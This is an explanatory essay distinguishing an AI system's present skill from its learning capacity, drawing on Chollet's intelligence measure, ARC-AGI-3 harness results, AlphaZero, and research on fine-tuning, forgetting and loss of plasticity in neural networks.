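# Specialised AI systems, general learning capacity, and the difference between AGI and superintelligence

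## Skill, learning capacity and the kinds of specialisation

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system performs one task or a small family of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks, although definitions vary. Superintelligence means intelligence far above the human level across virtually all domains, so a system that far exceeds humans in only one domain is not superintelligent. Chess programs, for example, have outplayed every human for about two decades but can do nothing else, so they are narrow superhuman systems.

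Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and head of the company Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that the term "AGI" exists largely as a reaction to "narrow AI". In his account, a chess program could beat Kasparov but do nothing else, so people asked for a program that could do everything. Both labels describe what a finished system does and leave out what it could still learn. This omission matters because a system can behave narrowly for different reasons. It may be unable to learn anything else, its developers may have trained it on only one task, or its users may never ask it for more.

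### Skill and learning capacity

A system's skill is what it can do now, without further learning. Its learning capacity is the range of skills it could acquire, along with the data, time and computation each would require. A person who has never seen a chessboard has no skill at chess but may well have a large capacity to learn it. A system's behaviour is specialised if it performs well only on a small set of tasks, or much better on those tasks than on others. Specialisation in this sense describes the system's skill, and its implications for learning capacity depend on how the system came to behave that way.

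The AI researcher François Chollet built a definition of intelligence on this distinction in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", with respect to priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. The scope is the set of tasks used to judge the system. Priors are whatever the system has before it starts learning, such as a programmer's handwritten rules for judging a game position. Experience is the data or practice it then gets. Generalisation difficulty is roughly how much the tasks it faces differ from those it has practised.

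If two programs reach the same strength at chess, the one that began with less chess knowledge and played fewer games is the more intelligent on Chollet's definition. Their ratings alone don't show which one that is. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs a series of benchmarks based on Chollet's work, says that developers with unlimited priors or training data can "buy" skill for a system, which masks how well the system generalises.

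The commentary *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, though it grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. The distinction between skill and learning capacity holds either way, because it requires only that a system can have one without the other.

Learning is harder to measure than skill. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper behind ARC Prize's latest benchmark, describes one method. A test-taker enters an unfamiliar game-like environment, has to work out both the mechanics and the goal, and is scored on the number of actions it needs on first exposure. The score for each level is the square of its efficiency relative to a human baseline, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes four times as many gets about 6%. *Definitional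 alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that benchmarks of this family may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. A good score would then be evidence of efficient learning within that class, and any broader claim would need a separate argument.

### The levels at which an AI system learns

A neural network computes its outputs from its inputs using a large set of numbers called weights. A training algorithm sets these weights, usually from a random start. The first and broadest stage of training a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is pre-training, in which the model mostly predicts the next piece of text in a very large body of text. Developers can then fine-tune the model by training the same weights further on a narrower set of data or tasks. A model can also pick up a task from instructions or examples in its input without any change to its weights.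 This is called in-context learning, and its effect lasts only while they remain in the input. Software around the model can also save notes, fetch documents or run other programs, so that the whole system gets better at a task while the model stays the same.

Further training can cause forgetting, the loss of old skills through training on new ones. It can also reduce a network's plasticity, its remaining ability to learn new tasks. A network might have either problem without the other. Continual learning, in which a system keeps learning throughout its use and retains what it learned before, requires avoiding both.

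AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, illustrates how much depends on the level one has in mind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave a single algorithm the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and no other knowledge of the games. The network takes in a board position and returns a probability for each possible move, **p**, and an estimate of the final outcome, v. A search procedure uses both to simulate continuations, favouring moves that look strong and that it has tried little so far, and arrives at an improved set of move probabilities, **π**. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the quantity

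l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The squared term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The logarithmic term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those the search found, and the term with the constant c discourages large weights. A better network improves the search, which then supplies better targets for the network.

Nothing in this loop is specific to one game. The researchers used the same architecture and settings for all three games, except for the amount of random exploration, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves in each game. AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo in under two. The fully trained versions played matches of 100 games each. They lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo, and at Go they beat AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, by 60 to 40.

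Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each of chess, shogi and Go, every one from random weights. Whether AlphaZero is narrow depends on whether the name refers to the algorithm or to a trained network. The algorithm can learn at least these three games to a superhuman level. The trained Go network cannot even take in a chess position, because its inputs encode a Go board and its outputs are Go moves. With new input and output layers, it might learn chess faster or slower than a fresh network. The experiment didn't test this, since no instance started from another's weights.

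*Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with the first proof that a program can be both general and strong. That is fair as a description of the algorithm, although "general" here covers only three two-player board games with exact rules and no hidden information. Training ran for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions counting repeats, and used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games. In Chollet's terms, AlphaZero starts with very few priors and reaches very high skill, but needs an enormous amount of experience to get there.

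With language models, the levels above the weights also affect performance. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two very different scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness, which produced the lower score, lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter, which produced the higher one, preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its result at maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

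OpenAI had described a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) opens with a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard got beyond the first level. Sol solved all six levels once the harness retained its reasoning. OpenAI has an obvious interest in reporting the higher score, but ARC Prize's own numbers for Astra are consistent with this effect. Scores from the two harnesses are easy to mix up. A widely repeated comparison gave 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, and TNW, which had also printed it, later pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

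The model's weights stay fixed during such a test. Whatever it learns about a game is stored in its input or saved state, so in a new session without them it would have to learn the game again from scratch. ARC Prize reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. This result applies to the model together with its harness, over the length of one game, and doesn't show whether the same learning could be made to last.

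### Specialisation by design, by training and by use

A system is specialised by design when its architecture fits one problem. The 2016 version of Stockfish is a clear example. Its programmers described each chess position by hand-chosen features, such as piece values, king safety and possession of both bishops, and tuned a weight for each. The search that uses these features relies on many shortcuts specific to chess. The program could not learn shogi through practice; people would have to rewrite it. Silver and colleagues write that chess programs in general do not carry over to other problems "without significant human effort".

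Specialisation by training happens when developers train a general architecture on a narrow task, as DeepMind did with the AlphaZero network for Go. Specialisation by use happens when someone uses a broad system for a single task, without changing the system.

Real systems mix these. Every learner has an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that favours some explanations of its data over others, and AlphaZero's suited Go better than chess. Its network applies the same local pattern detectors all over the board, which matches Go, where the rules are the same at every point. This fits chess less well, because a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting rank and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. AlphaZero still learned chess, so a system can learn a skill that its design fits poorly. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is more specialised.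 *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) attributes its gains to task-specific training and architectural choices.

The difference between training and use is harder to see from outside. Suppose a hospital wants a language model to write radiology reports. It could leave the weights unchanged and put an instruction at the start of every input, or it could fine-tune the model on many thousands of old reports. A doctor who reads only the output might notice no difference. But if the instruction is removed and each model is asked for a sonnet, the first can write whatever it could before, because its weights haven't changed. The fine-tuned model may also manage a sonnet, or it may produce a bad one or a radiology report.

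A failure here could still mean either that the fine-tuning destroyed the old skill or that it only made the model very unlikely to show it. Briefly retraining the model on verse would be a better test. If the skill came back after far fewer examples than a fresh network needs, much of what supported it must have survived. The supplier presumably also still has a copy of the pre-trained weights, from which it could soon make a legal assistant. "This system can only do radiology" might therefore be true of the model as the hospital runs it, doubtful of the fine-tuned weights if they were trained further, and false of the pre-trained model.

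A newborn child, by contrast, has hardly any skills but a very large capacity to acquire them. The levels fit a child only loosely, since a brain has no separate phases of training and use. Evolution, which supplied the priors, is the nearest thing to an earlier training stage. Sutskever told Patel that evolution has probably given people strong priors for vision, hearing and locomotion. Mathematics and coding are too recent for that, so he takes the human ability to learn them as a sign that people have better learning machinery than current models. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because new skills may draw on old priors. A programmer, for example, still uses memory, language and a sense of space.

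Specialised behaviour can coexist with general learning capacity when the specialisation comes only from how a system is used. When it comes from design, the architecture may rule out most other skills. Specialisation that comes from training is harder to judge, because the answer depends on how narrow training affects a network's old skills and its plasticity.

Definitions of AGI and superintelligence also differ in whether they require present skill, learning capacity or something else. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI partly by whether a system must do tasks or learn to do them. ARC Prize calls a system AGI if it can match the learning efficiency of humans. Sutskever agreed when Patel summed up his idea of superintelligence as a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how. He imagined its first release as a "superintelligent 15-year-old",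 eager and largely ignorant. Such a system would not yet count as an AGI at its release if the definition covered only present skill.

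## What narrow behaviour shows about a system's capacity

Narrow behaviour is weak evidence of narrow learning capacity. What a system does also depends on what its developers trained it to do and what its users ask of it, so a system with broad capacity can still behave narrowly. For example, the hospital's language model may be able to learn other tasks even if an observer has seen only its radiology reports.

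The argument shows that a system can have both specialised behaviour and general learning capacity, but not that any particular system has both. Each step also needs some qualification.

### The premises

Behaviour depends on all three factors, but they aren't independent. Training changes the weights, which partly determine how easily the system learns the next thing, so training also changes the system's capacity.

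It is almost obvious that narrow requests alone can narrow a system's behaviour. The claim about narrow training is less certain, because fine-tuning might destroy the capacity for other things. If it does, the argument would cover only systems that are narrow because of how people use them. Experiments on fine-tuning are relevant mainly to this second claim.

Narrow behaviour is weaker evidence of narrow capacity when people have made little effort to get anything else from the system. Suppose that systems with narrow capacity always behave narrowly, and that systems with broad capacity do so with probability q. Seeing narrow behaviour then multiplies the odds in favour of narrow capacity by 1/q. To use invented values, if most broad systems spend their time on one job, q might be 0.8, and the odds rise by only a quarter. If people have given the system varied training and varied requests,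 a broad system would be unlikely to still do only one thing, so q might be 0.05, and the odds rise twentyfold.

One objection to this argument is that anyone can claim an unexercised capacity for anything, such as a pocket calculator's capacity to write poetry. The objection is more serious for neural networks, because a large network with random weights could in principle learn a huge range of tasks, given enough data. If that were sufficient for general capacity, nearly every large network would have it, and saying so would not distinguish one network from another.

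The claim that the hospital's model could learn other tasks has content only if its defender says the model would need less data or training than some baseline. Needing about as much data for new tasks as an untrained network would count against this claim. A different claim is that the model still has an old skill it no longer shows. It would count against that claim if the skill stayed absent under every kind of instruction, left no trace in the network's internal activity, and took as long to relearn as to learn from scratch.

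### Measuring the cost of a new task

A tester can measure how much learning capacity a system lost through specialisation by training three networks with the same architecture on the same new task: the specialised system, the general model it was made from, and a network with random weights. The tester sets a pass mark and counts how many examples each network needs to reach it.

In an invented example, the task is to sort legal contracts by type, which neither trained model has done before. The radiology model needs 260 examples, its general parent 200, and the untrained copy 20,000.

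The radiology model needs 260 examples and its parent needs 200, so specialisation added 60 examples, or 30%. The untrained copy needs 20,000, about 77 times as many as the radiology model, so the radiology model has kept most of what made its parent a quick learner. Comparing the parent with the untrained copy checks the test itself. If the parent had also needed 20,000 examples, the task would have drawn on nothing from pre-training, and we could not have used it to find out what the radiology model had kept.

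A different result could have refuted the coexistence claim for this model. If the model had needed close to 20,000 examples on contracts and on a range of other tasks, it would have had no advantage over the untrained copy. A figure well above 20,000 would mean that its weights were a worse starting point than random numbers, which can happen when a network loses its ability to learn new tasks. At 6,000 examples, it would need about a third as many as the untrained copy but thirty times as many as its parent. I would then report both ratios, because I don't think a yes-or-no verdict would be useful.

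The test should use a varied set of tasks chosen in advance, because any single pair, such as radiology reports and contracts, may happen to share something useful. Each network needs its own learning rate, since a rate that works for random weights can wreck trained ones. The tasks also have to be new to the parent. If it had already seen thousands of sorted contracts, the 200 examples would only revive an old skill. In the specialised model, the quick return of an old skill would show that the skill had survived, which isn't quite the same as being able to learn a new one from few examples. The tester should also continue training beyond the pass mark, because two networks can reach it equally fast and then level off at different scores.

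### Skills that fine-tuning hides

A surviving skill is easiest to study in a model whose skills are known exactly. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, built small models for tasks that they had defined themselves. They also gave a definition of capability that doesn't depend on the model's final answer. Each input x has a part that identifies the task and a part x_d that carries the data. The model M has the capability C if, for every input of that task, there is some layer l at which

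Read_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d)

Here f_C gives the correct answer, and Read_l is a linear readout, a weighted sum of the network's internal activity at that layer. The model's output may still differ from that answer. A hidden skill in this sense has to leave a trace that a researcher can look for, and the calculator's poetry leaves none. The definition also ties a capability to a range of inputs, such as numbers of up to 8 bits for an 8-bit adder.

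In the main experiment, a small transformer (the architecture behind most language models) learned to count letters in strings, among other tasks. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string contained one more b than a. A model that could already count a's could therefore answer correctly by counting the a's and adding one.

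Models that had seen few b's in pre-training seem to have done roughly this. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned such a model at a low learning rate and then deleted just 5 to 15 neurons, it regained much of its ability to count a's and did worse on b's. They call the small added change a "wrapper" around the old skill.

They also retrained fine-tuned models on the old task, counting a's. Models with plenty of practice on b's in pre-training did it well again within 100 to 1,000 steps, while models with little such practice took about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count b's, but not a's, needed 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. Having once had the skill therefore helped by an amount that ranged from very large to fairly modest.

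A more realistic version used small language models that write simple stories. Jain and colleagues taught models to write stories with plot twists, fine-tuned them in several ways to stop, and then trained them to write twists again. They compared these models with a control that had never seen a twist in pre-training. The fairest comparison is with the two of the six fine-tuned models that began retraining with twists in 12% of their stories, the same share as the control. After 30 steps of retraining, they were at 56% and 44%, against 31% for the control. After 300 steps, they were at 69% and 81%, against 44%. By 3,000 steps, the control had caught up. Nearly all of these percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from a very small sample of stories, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

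These results support masking, but they come from fine-tuning at low learning rates, a tenth or a hundredth of the pre-training rate. At the higher of these rates, some models also lost part of the internal trace of the old skill. More forceful training may therefore do more than add a wrapper.

When a larger language model is fine-tuned on one task, much of the damage to its performance on other tasks can come from the format of the answers. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a model with 13 billion parameters, to judge whether one sentence follows from another by answering only "True" or "False". After 300 steps, 90% of its answers to trivia questions were "True" or "False", even though each question came with a worked example. After 500 steps, it also gave one of those two answers more than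 99% of the time when asked to translate English into German.

Its score on the trivia benchmark fell from 17.58 to 0.15, and its scores on translation and summarisation fell to zero. On another true-or-false task about sentence meaning, which required the format it had been trained to use, its score rose from 46.43 to 73.21. Someone who tested it only on trivia might have thought it had lost nearly all its knowledge.

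To check what the model learned first, Wang and colleagues shuffled the true-or-false labels at random, which removes the meaning of the task and leaves only its format. At the start of fine-tuning, the weight changes computed from the shuffled labels pointed in nearly the same direction as those from the real labels, with a cosine similarity close to 1. By step 400 the similarity had dropped to about 0.2. The model was mostly learning the format at first, which is also when its trivia answers disappeared.

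The researchers then tried to keep the format out of the weights. They froze the model and trained a "soft prompt", a short string of adjustable numbers placed before the input. Next they froze the soft prompt and fine-tuned the model with it in place. For other tasks they removed the soft prompt. A model trained this way scored 92.78 on the sentence task, slightly above the 92.06 from ordinary fine-tuning, and its trivia score was 17.64, practically the same as before any fine-tuning.

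This shows that a model can specialise without losing its ability to pick up other tasks from its input. It is less clear what it shows about the model fine-tuned in the ordinary way, because the soft-prompt model was trained separately. Nobody recovered the trivia answers from the damaged model itself in that comparison. The rapid loss and fixed answer format make masking the likelier explanation, but brief retraining of the kind Jain and colleagues used would test this more directly.

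The soft prompt also didn't prevent every loss. When Wang and colleagues used the same method to train the model to translate English into French, its English-to-German score rose from 3.97 to 15.52, but its trivia score fell from 17.58 to 13.63. The format explanation doesn't obviously account for that drop, some of which may be real forgetting.

### How much a model forgets

How much a model forgets also depends on how developers teach it the narrow task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers it is given. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

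In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, separately on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on old ones. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old tasks stayed nearly flat as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning produced similar gains on the new task but substantially lowered scores on the old ones, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

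Their explanation uses a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If π₀ is the model before fine-tuning and π the model afterwards, they compute

E_x [ Σ_y π₀(y|x) log ( π₀(y|x) / π(y|x) ) ]

where x ranges over inputs from the new task and y over possible answers. The value is zero if the model's answers haven't changed and grows as the new model gives less probability to answers that the old one favoured. It requires no data from the old tasks, which is useful because nobody can list everything a language model could do before.

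Shenfeld and colleagues used a toy problem to test this idea thoroughly. A small network had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. Suppose, with invented figures, that the network is given an image of a 4 and assigns a probability of 0.4 to "4", 0.2 to "8" and 0.4 to various odd digits. Reinforcement learning rewards both even labels, so the network can become fully correct while keeping their ratio, with two thirds on "4" and one third on "8". If the supervised labels were instead always "0", the network would have to move all its probability to a label that had started with almost none.

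In this toy problem, the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about its other task, classifying pictures of clothing. The size of the change in the weights accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

However, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which fully correct labels for the digit task were closest to the network's original answers and trained it on those. Forgetting seems to depend on how far training moves the model's answers, rather than on reinforcement learning itself. Reinforcement learning moves them less because it starts from answers the model already gives. Their proof covers a simplified case and uses the divergence in the opposite direction, from π to π₀, but that version also predicted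 forgetting well in the toy problem, at 93%.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how training a model only on mathematics affects its other skills. They surveyed more than 20 published reasoning models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning transferred their gains more widely. Because those models differed in many other ways, the researchers also ran a controlled comparison. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a general model that had only been pre-trained, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned from a larger model's worked solutions, and another learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers.

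| Benchmark | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME24) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Conversational questions (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

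Mathematics training can transfer to other domains, as it did in both copies. The copy trained with reinforcement learning gained 11 points in programming, although its training included no programming problems. Supervised fine-tuning improved the other copy's science and planning but badly damaged its instruction-following.

The planning scores are a bit suspicious. Another supervised copy, which learned from shorter solutions, gained only 3 points in competition mathematics but went from 10.7 to 69.3 in planning. Training that improved its mathematics so little seems unlikely to have taught it that much about planning. The base model may already have been able to solve many of the planning problems but failed to give its answers in a form the benchmark accepted. If so, even a broad model with no specialised training can look much less capable than it is.

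Huan and colleagues' overall measure of transfer calls for similar caution. It is the average relative gain on a group of benchmarks divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. For tasks that need little reasoning, this gives +29.3% for the copy trained with reinforcement learning and −41.2% for the supervised copy in the table. But almost nine tenths of the positive figure comes from conversational questions, where the starting score was only 10. The reinforcement learning copy kept its skill at following instructions but barely improved it.

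Some of the supervised copy's losses also look like masking. Huan and colleagues asked the models for a resignation email and counted the words or word pieces whose ranking had shifted compared with the base model. Reinforcement learning had shifted 14 and supervised fine-tuning 158. The supervised copy's list included many instances of "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which suit a long mathematical solution but not an email. This resembles the true-or-false answers to trivia questions, but Huan and colleagues did not retrain the copy to test whether it still had the ability to follow instructions.

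Later work gives some support to the idea that forgetting has more than one cause. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, distinguish "collision", where a few training examples conflict strongly with what the model already does, from "erosion", where many weak conflicts add up. To detect a likely collision they compute

E = 1 − 2π(y) + Σ_j π(j)²

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives to the correct next word and the sum runs over all possible words. If a model is 95% sure of one word and training demands another to which it gave 1%, E is about 1.88. If it was already 95% sure of the right word, E is close to zero. Answers that a model produces itself will seldom contain words it considered nearly impossible, which would help explain why reinforcement learning forgets less.

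Ren and colleagues report that leaving out the training examples with extreme values of E reduces collision. Giving the new answers a separate format reduces erosion, and the model still learns the new task. The format result fits Wang and colleagues' account well, although it comes from a different experiment.

Other evidence points to real loss. In *Why Do Neural Networks Forget*, Zhu and Jin (2026) trained small image networks on one task after another and tracked their effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that a network's weights or internal activity use. Forgetting correlated with falling effective rank, which Zhu and Jin interpret as new tasks overwriting old representations. In their handwritten-digit experiment, each task had its own output layer, so a change of answer format can't explain the loss. We can't infer from a correlation in small image classifiers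 how often such loss occurs in large language models, but the result does rule out treating all forgetting as masking.

The experiments make the premise about narrow training credible for models with broad pre-training. Gentle fine-tuning often preserves much more ability than the model's behaviour suggests, and the training method strongly affects what the model keeps. But most of this evidence concerns skills the models had before fine-tuning, and it comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters. It bears less directly on how much training a specialised model would need to learn something new to both it and its parent model.

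### The two programming students

Sutskever reads the behaviour of current models differently. In his interview with Patel, he described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every problem available, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said current models are "much more like the first student", only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and generate variations.

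He wanted to explain why models do so well on hard tests but still make strange mistakes in ordinary work. His example was a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one and, when the user points this out, brings back the first. He suggested that reinforcement learning might make models too narrowly focused, or that developers might unintentionally choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on. If models also generalise poorly, that choice would produce high test scores without comparable ability in ordinary work.

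On this view, current models learn poorly, and an enormous amount of training conceals it. Their narrowness doesn't hide a broader ability. The coexistence argument alone doesn't refute this. Its premise that narrow behaviour can come from narrow training also suggests that broad behaviour can come from broad training, so a model that does many things well may still be slow to learn anything new.

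Patel asked what the talented student had been doing before the 100 hours. Sutskever answered that such people have an "it" factor, and that he had known one as an undergraduate. Patel then suggested that pre-training might amount to 10,000 hours of practice that the model gets without extra effort. Sutskever found it hard to say how models rely on their pre-training data and didn't think pre-training has a human counterpart.

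The comparison leaves out how good the drilled student was after 100 hours, by which time the talented student had reached a high level. The drilled student chose to practise for 10,000 hours but may have become good sooner, and so might have the "it" factor as well. To find out, someone would have to give both students an unfamiliar subject and count the hours each needs to learn it.

Huan and colleagues' model improved at programming after training on mathematics, which counts somewhat against the idea that reinforcement learning on one kind of problem only produces a contest specialist. However, both benchmarks consist of well-defined problems with answers that a computer can check, and neither measures the judgement in ordinary work that Sutskever was complaining about. GPT-6 Astra's later success with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is harder to reconcile with the picture of a student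 who can only repeat drilled techniques, although the model had to retain what it learned only for the length of a game. A closer test of Sutskever's claim would give the same unfamiliar program to a model with heavy contest training and to the general model it was trained from, and count how many corrections each needs before it stops bringing back old bugs.

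## How specialisation can reduce later learning

Specialisation can also reduce a network's plasticity, its ability to learn new tasks. If the hospital's radiology model lost enough plasticity, it could be a worse starting point for learning a new task than random weights, even if it still performed just as well at radiology.

Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, treat plasticity as the relative improvement a network gets from a fixed amount of further training. If L₀ is its loss (its average error) on the new task at the start and L_k the expected loss after k training steps, they compute

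G = (L₀ − L_k) / L₀

A network whose loss falls from 2.0 to 1.0 and one whose loss falls from 0.2 to 0.1 both have a gain of 0.5. Without dividing by the starting loss, the second network would look less able to learn only because it started with a lower loss.

Masking hides a specialised system's capacity without reducing it. Loss of plasticity does reduce it, so it is a more serious challenge to the idea that a specialist can remain a general learner.

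### Two thousand image tasks

The best-known evidence is in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, which Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. In one experiment, they trained a network to tell apart two randomly chosen categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, then replaced the pair with another and kept training the same weights. Because the pairs were random, later ones should have been no harder on average than earlier ones.

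*Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), a preprint of the work, reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th. A linear network, which can only add up weighted pixel values, reaches about the same accuracy as the second figure. Guessing would give 50%, so the deep network could still learn something, but its many layers no longer gave it any advantage. The same decline occurred with a wide range of architectures and optimisers, and common training aids such as dropout didn't prevent it.

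J. Fernando Hernandez-Garcia, one of the researchers, told the University of Alberta (2024) that the team was the first to demonstrate the phenomenon and explain why it matters for current systems. But his later paper with Figliolia and Millidge, *Can Scale Save Us from Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), traces the basic observation to work published in 2000. The *Nature* paper showed how widely the problem affects standard modern methods.

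Dohare and colleagues also proposed a remedy called continual backpropagation. Ordinary backpropagation works out how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) describes a version of the new algorithm that also gives a small fraction of the less-used units new random weights after each example. This keeps replenishing the varied random units that a network builds on, which ordinary training supplies only at the start. The researchers found that plasticity then seemed to last indefinitely. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, also helped substantially, especially when combined with small random changes to the weights.

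Success here means learning the current pair well, whether or not the network can still recognise the first.

### How a network becomes harder to train

One cause of reduced learning is that some units stop responding to their inputs. A common type of unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Training on an old task can shift a unit's weights so far that the sum is negative for every input, so the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then do not change the output, so the gradient, which training uses to adjust each weight, is also zero. The unit stays inactive unless earlier layers change what it receives. A unit whose sum is always positive still gets a gradient, but it only outputs a weighted sum, which adds little to the range of functions the network can represent.

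Weights also tend to grow during long training. Many networks contain normalisation layers that rescale their activity, so doubling the weights before such a layer leaves the output unchanged. The effect of an update then depends on its size relative to the weights. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, express this as an effective learning rate. It is η/‖θ‖² for plain gradient descent and η/‖θ‖ for optimisers such as Adam, which standardise the size of each update, where η is the learning rate the engineer sets and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. If η stays fixed while the weights triple in size, the effective rate falls to a ninth of its earlier value for gradient descent and a third for Adam.

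A third change is a fall in the rank of the internal representation. If we record a layer's activity for many inputs, we get a matrix whose singular values σᵢ measure how strongly the activity varies along each independent direction. Dividing each by their sum gives shares pᵢ, and the effective rank is

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

With four equally strong directions, the effective rank is 4. If one direction has 97% of the total strength and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. A network with such a low effective rank represents many different inputs in nearly the same way. If a new task depends on differences that this representation leaves out, the later layers cannot use them.

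The last change concerns the curvature of the loss. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights, and each of its eigenvalues gives the curvature along one direction. An eigenvalue near zero means that the loss is almost flat or straight that way. Prakash, He and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, show why this matters using a simplified network whose output is linear in the weights being trained. Its error on a new task splits into independent components, and K steps of gradient descent multiply each of them by

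(1 − ηλ)^K

Here λ is an eigenvalue of a matrix that describes how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights. When suitably weighted for the loss, this matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as a standard approximation to the Hessian.

Suppose, for illustration, that η is 0.01 and K is 1,000. A component with λ = 1 shrinks to about 0.004% of its original size. A component with λ = 0.01 only shrinks to 90%, and would need roughly a hundred times as many steps to shrink as far as the first. If most of the new task's error lies in such slow directions, training will fail within its budget even though the gradient never reaches zero.

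Prakash and colleagues call the disappearance of the useful directions "spectral collapse". In their own run of the ImageNet experiment, the Hessian had many useful directions at the start of the 100th task and very few at the start of the 1,400th. Across tasks, accuracy was higher when more of these directions remained at the start.

Prakash and colleagues examined whether the tasks themselves make learning harder, using Permuted MNIST, a benchmark that creates each new task by shuffling the pixels of handwritten digits in a new way. They prove that in an infinitely wide version of their simplified network, the matrix that governs learning is the same for every shuffle. A fresh network of this kind would therefore learn every task equally easily, so any difficulty with later tasks must come from what earlier training did to the weights. The proof doesn't cover ordinary networks of finite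 width, but it makes the same explanation more plausible for them.

Dead units lower the rank of a layer's activity, which can also lower the rank of the curvature in the next layer. In the approximation that Prakash and colleagues use, the rank of a layer's curvature equals the rank of the incoming activity multiplied by the rank of the gradients coming back. If these ranks were 50 and 20, the layer would have 1,000 curved directions, and halving the rank of the incoming activity would leave 500.

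High rank doesn't guarantee that a network can learn. Wang, Srinivasa and their co-authors construct a small network and a task with n possible inputs, where the effective rank of the representation is n − 2. With 100 inputs the rank would be 98, which would suggest that the network can learn well. The task is to output 1 for one input, −1 for another and 0 for all the rest. The network's final layer cannot use the direction this task needs, so the gradient is exactly zero, and changing the learning rate or the number of steps doesn't help. A sufficiently wide network with random weights could, with high probability, remove nearly all the error in a single step.

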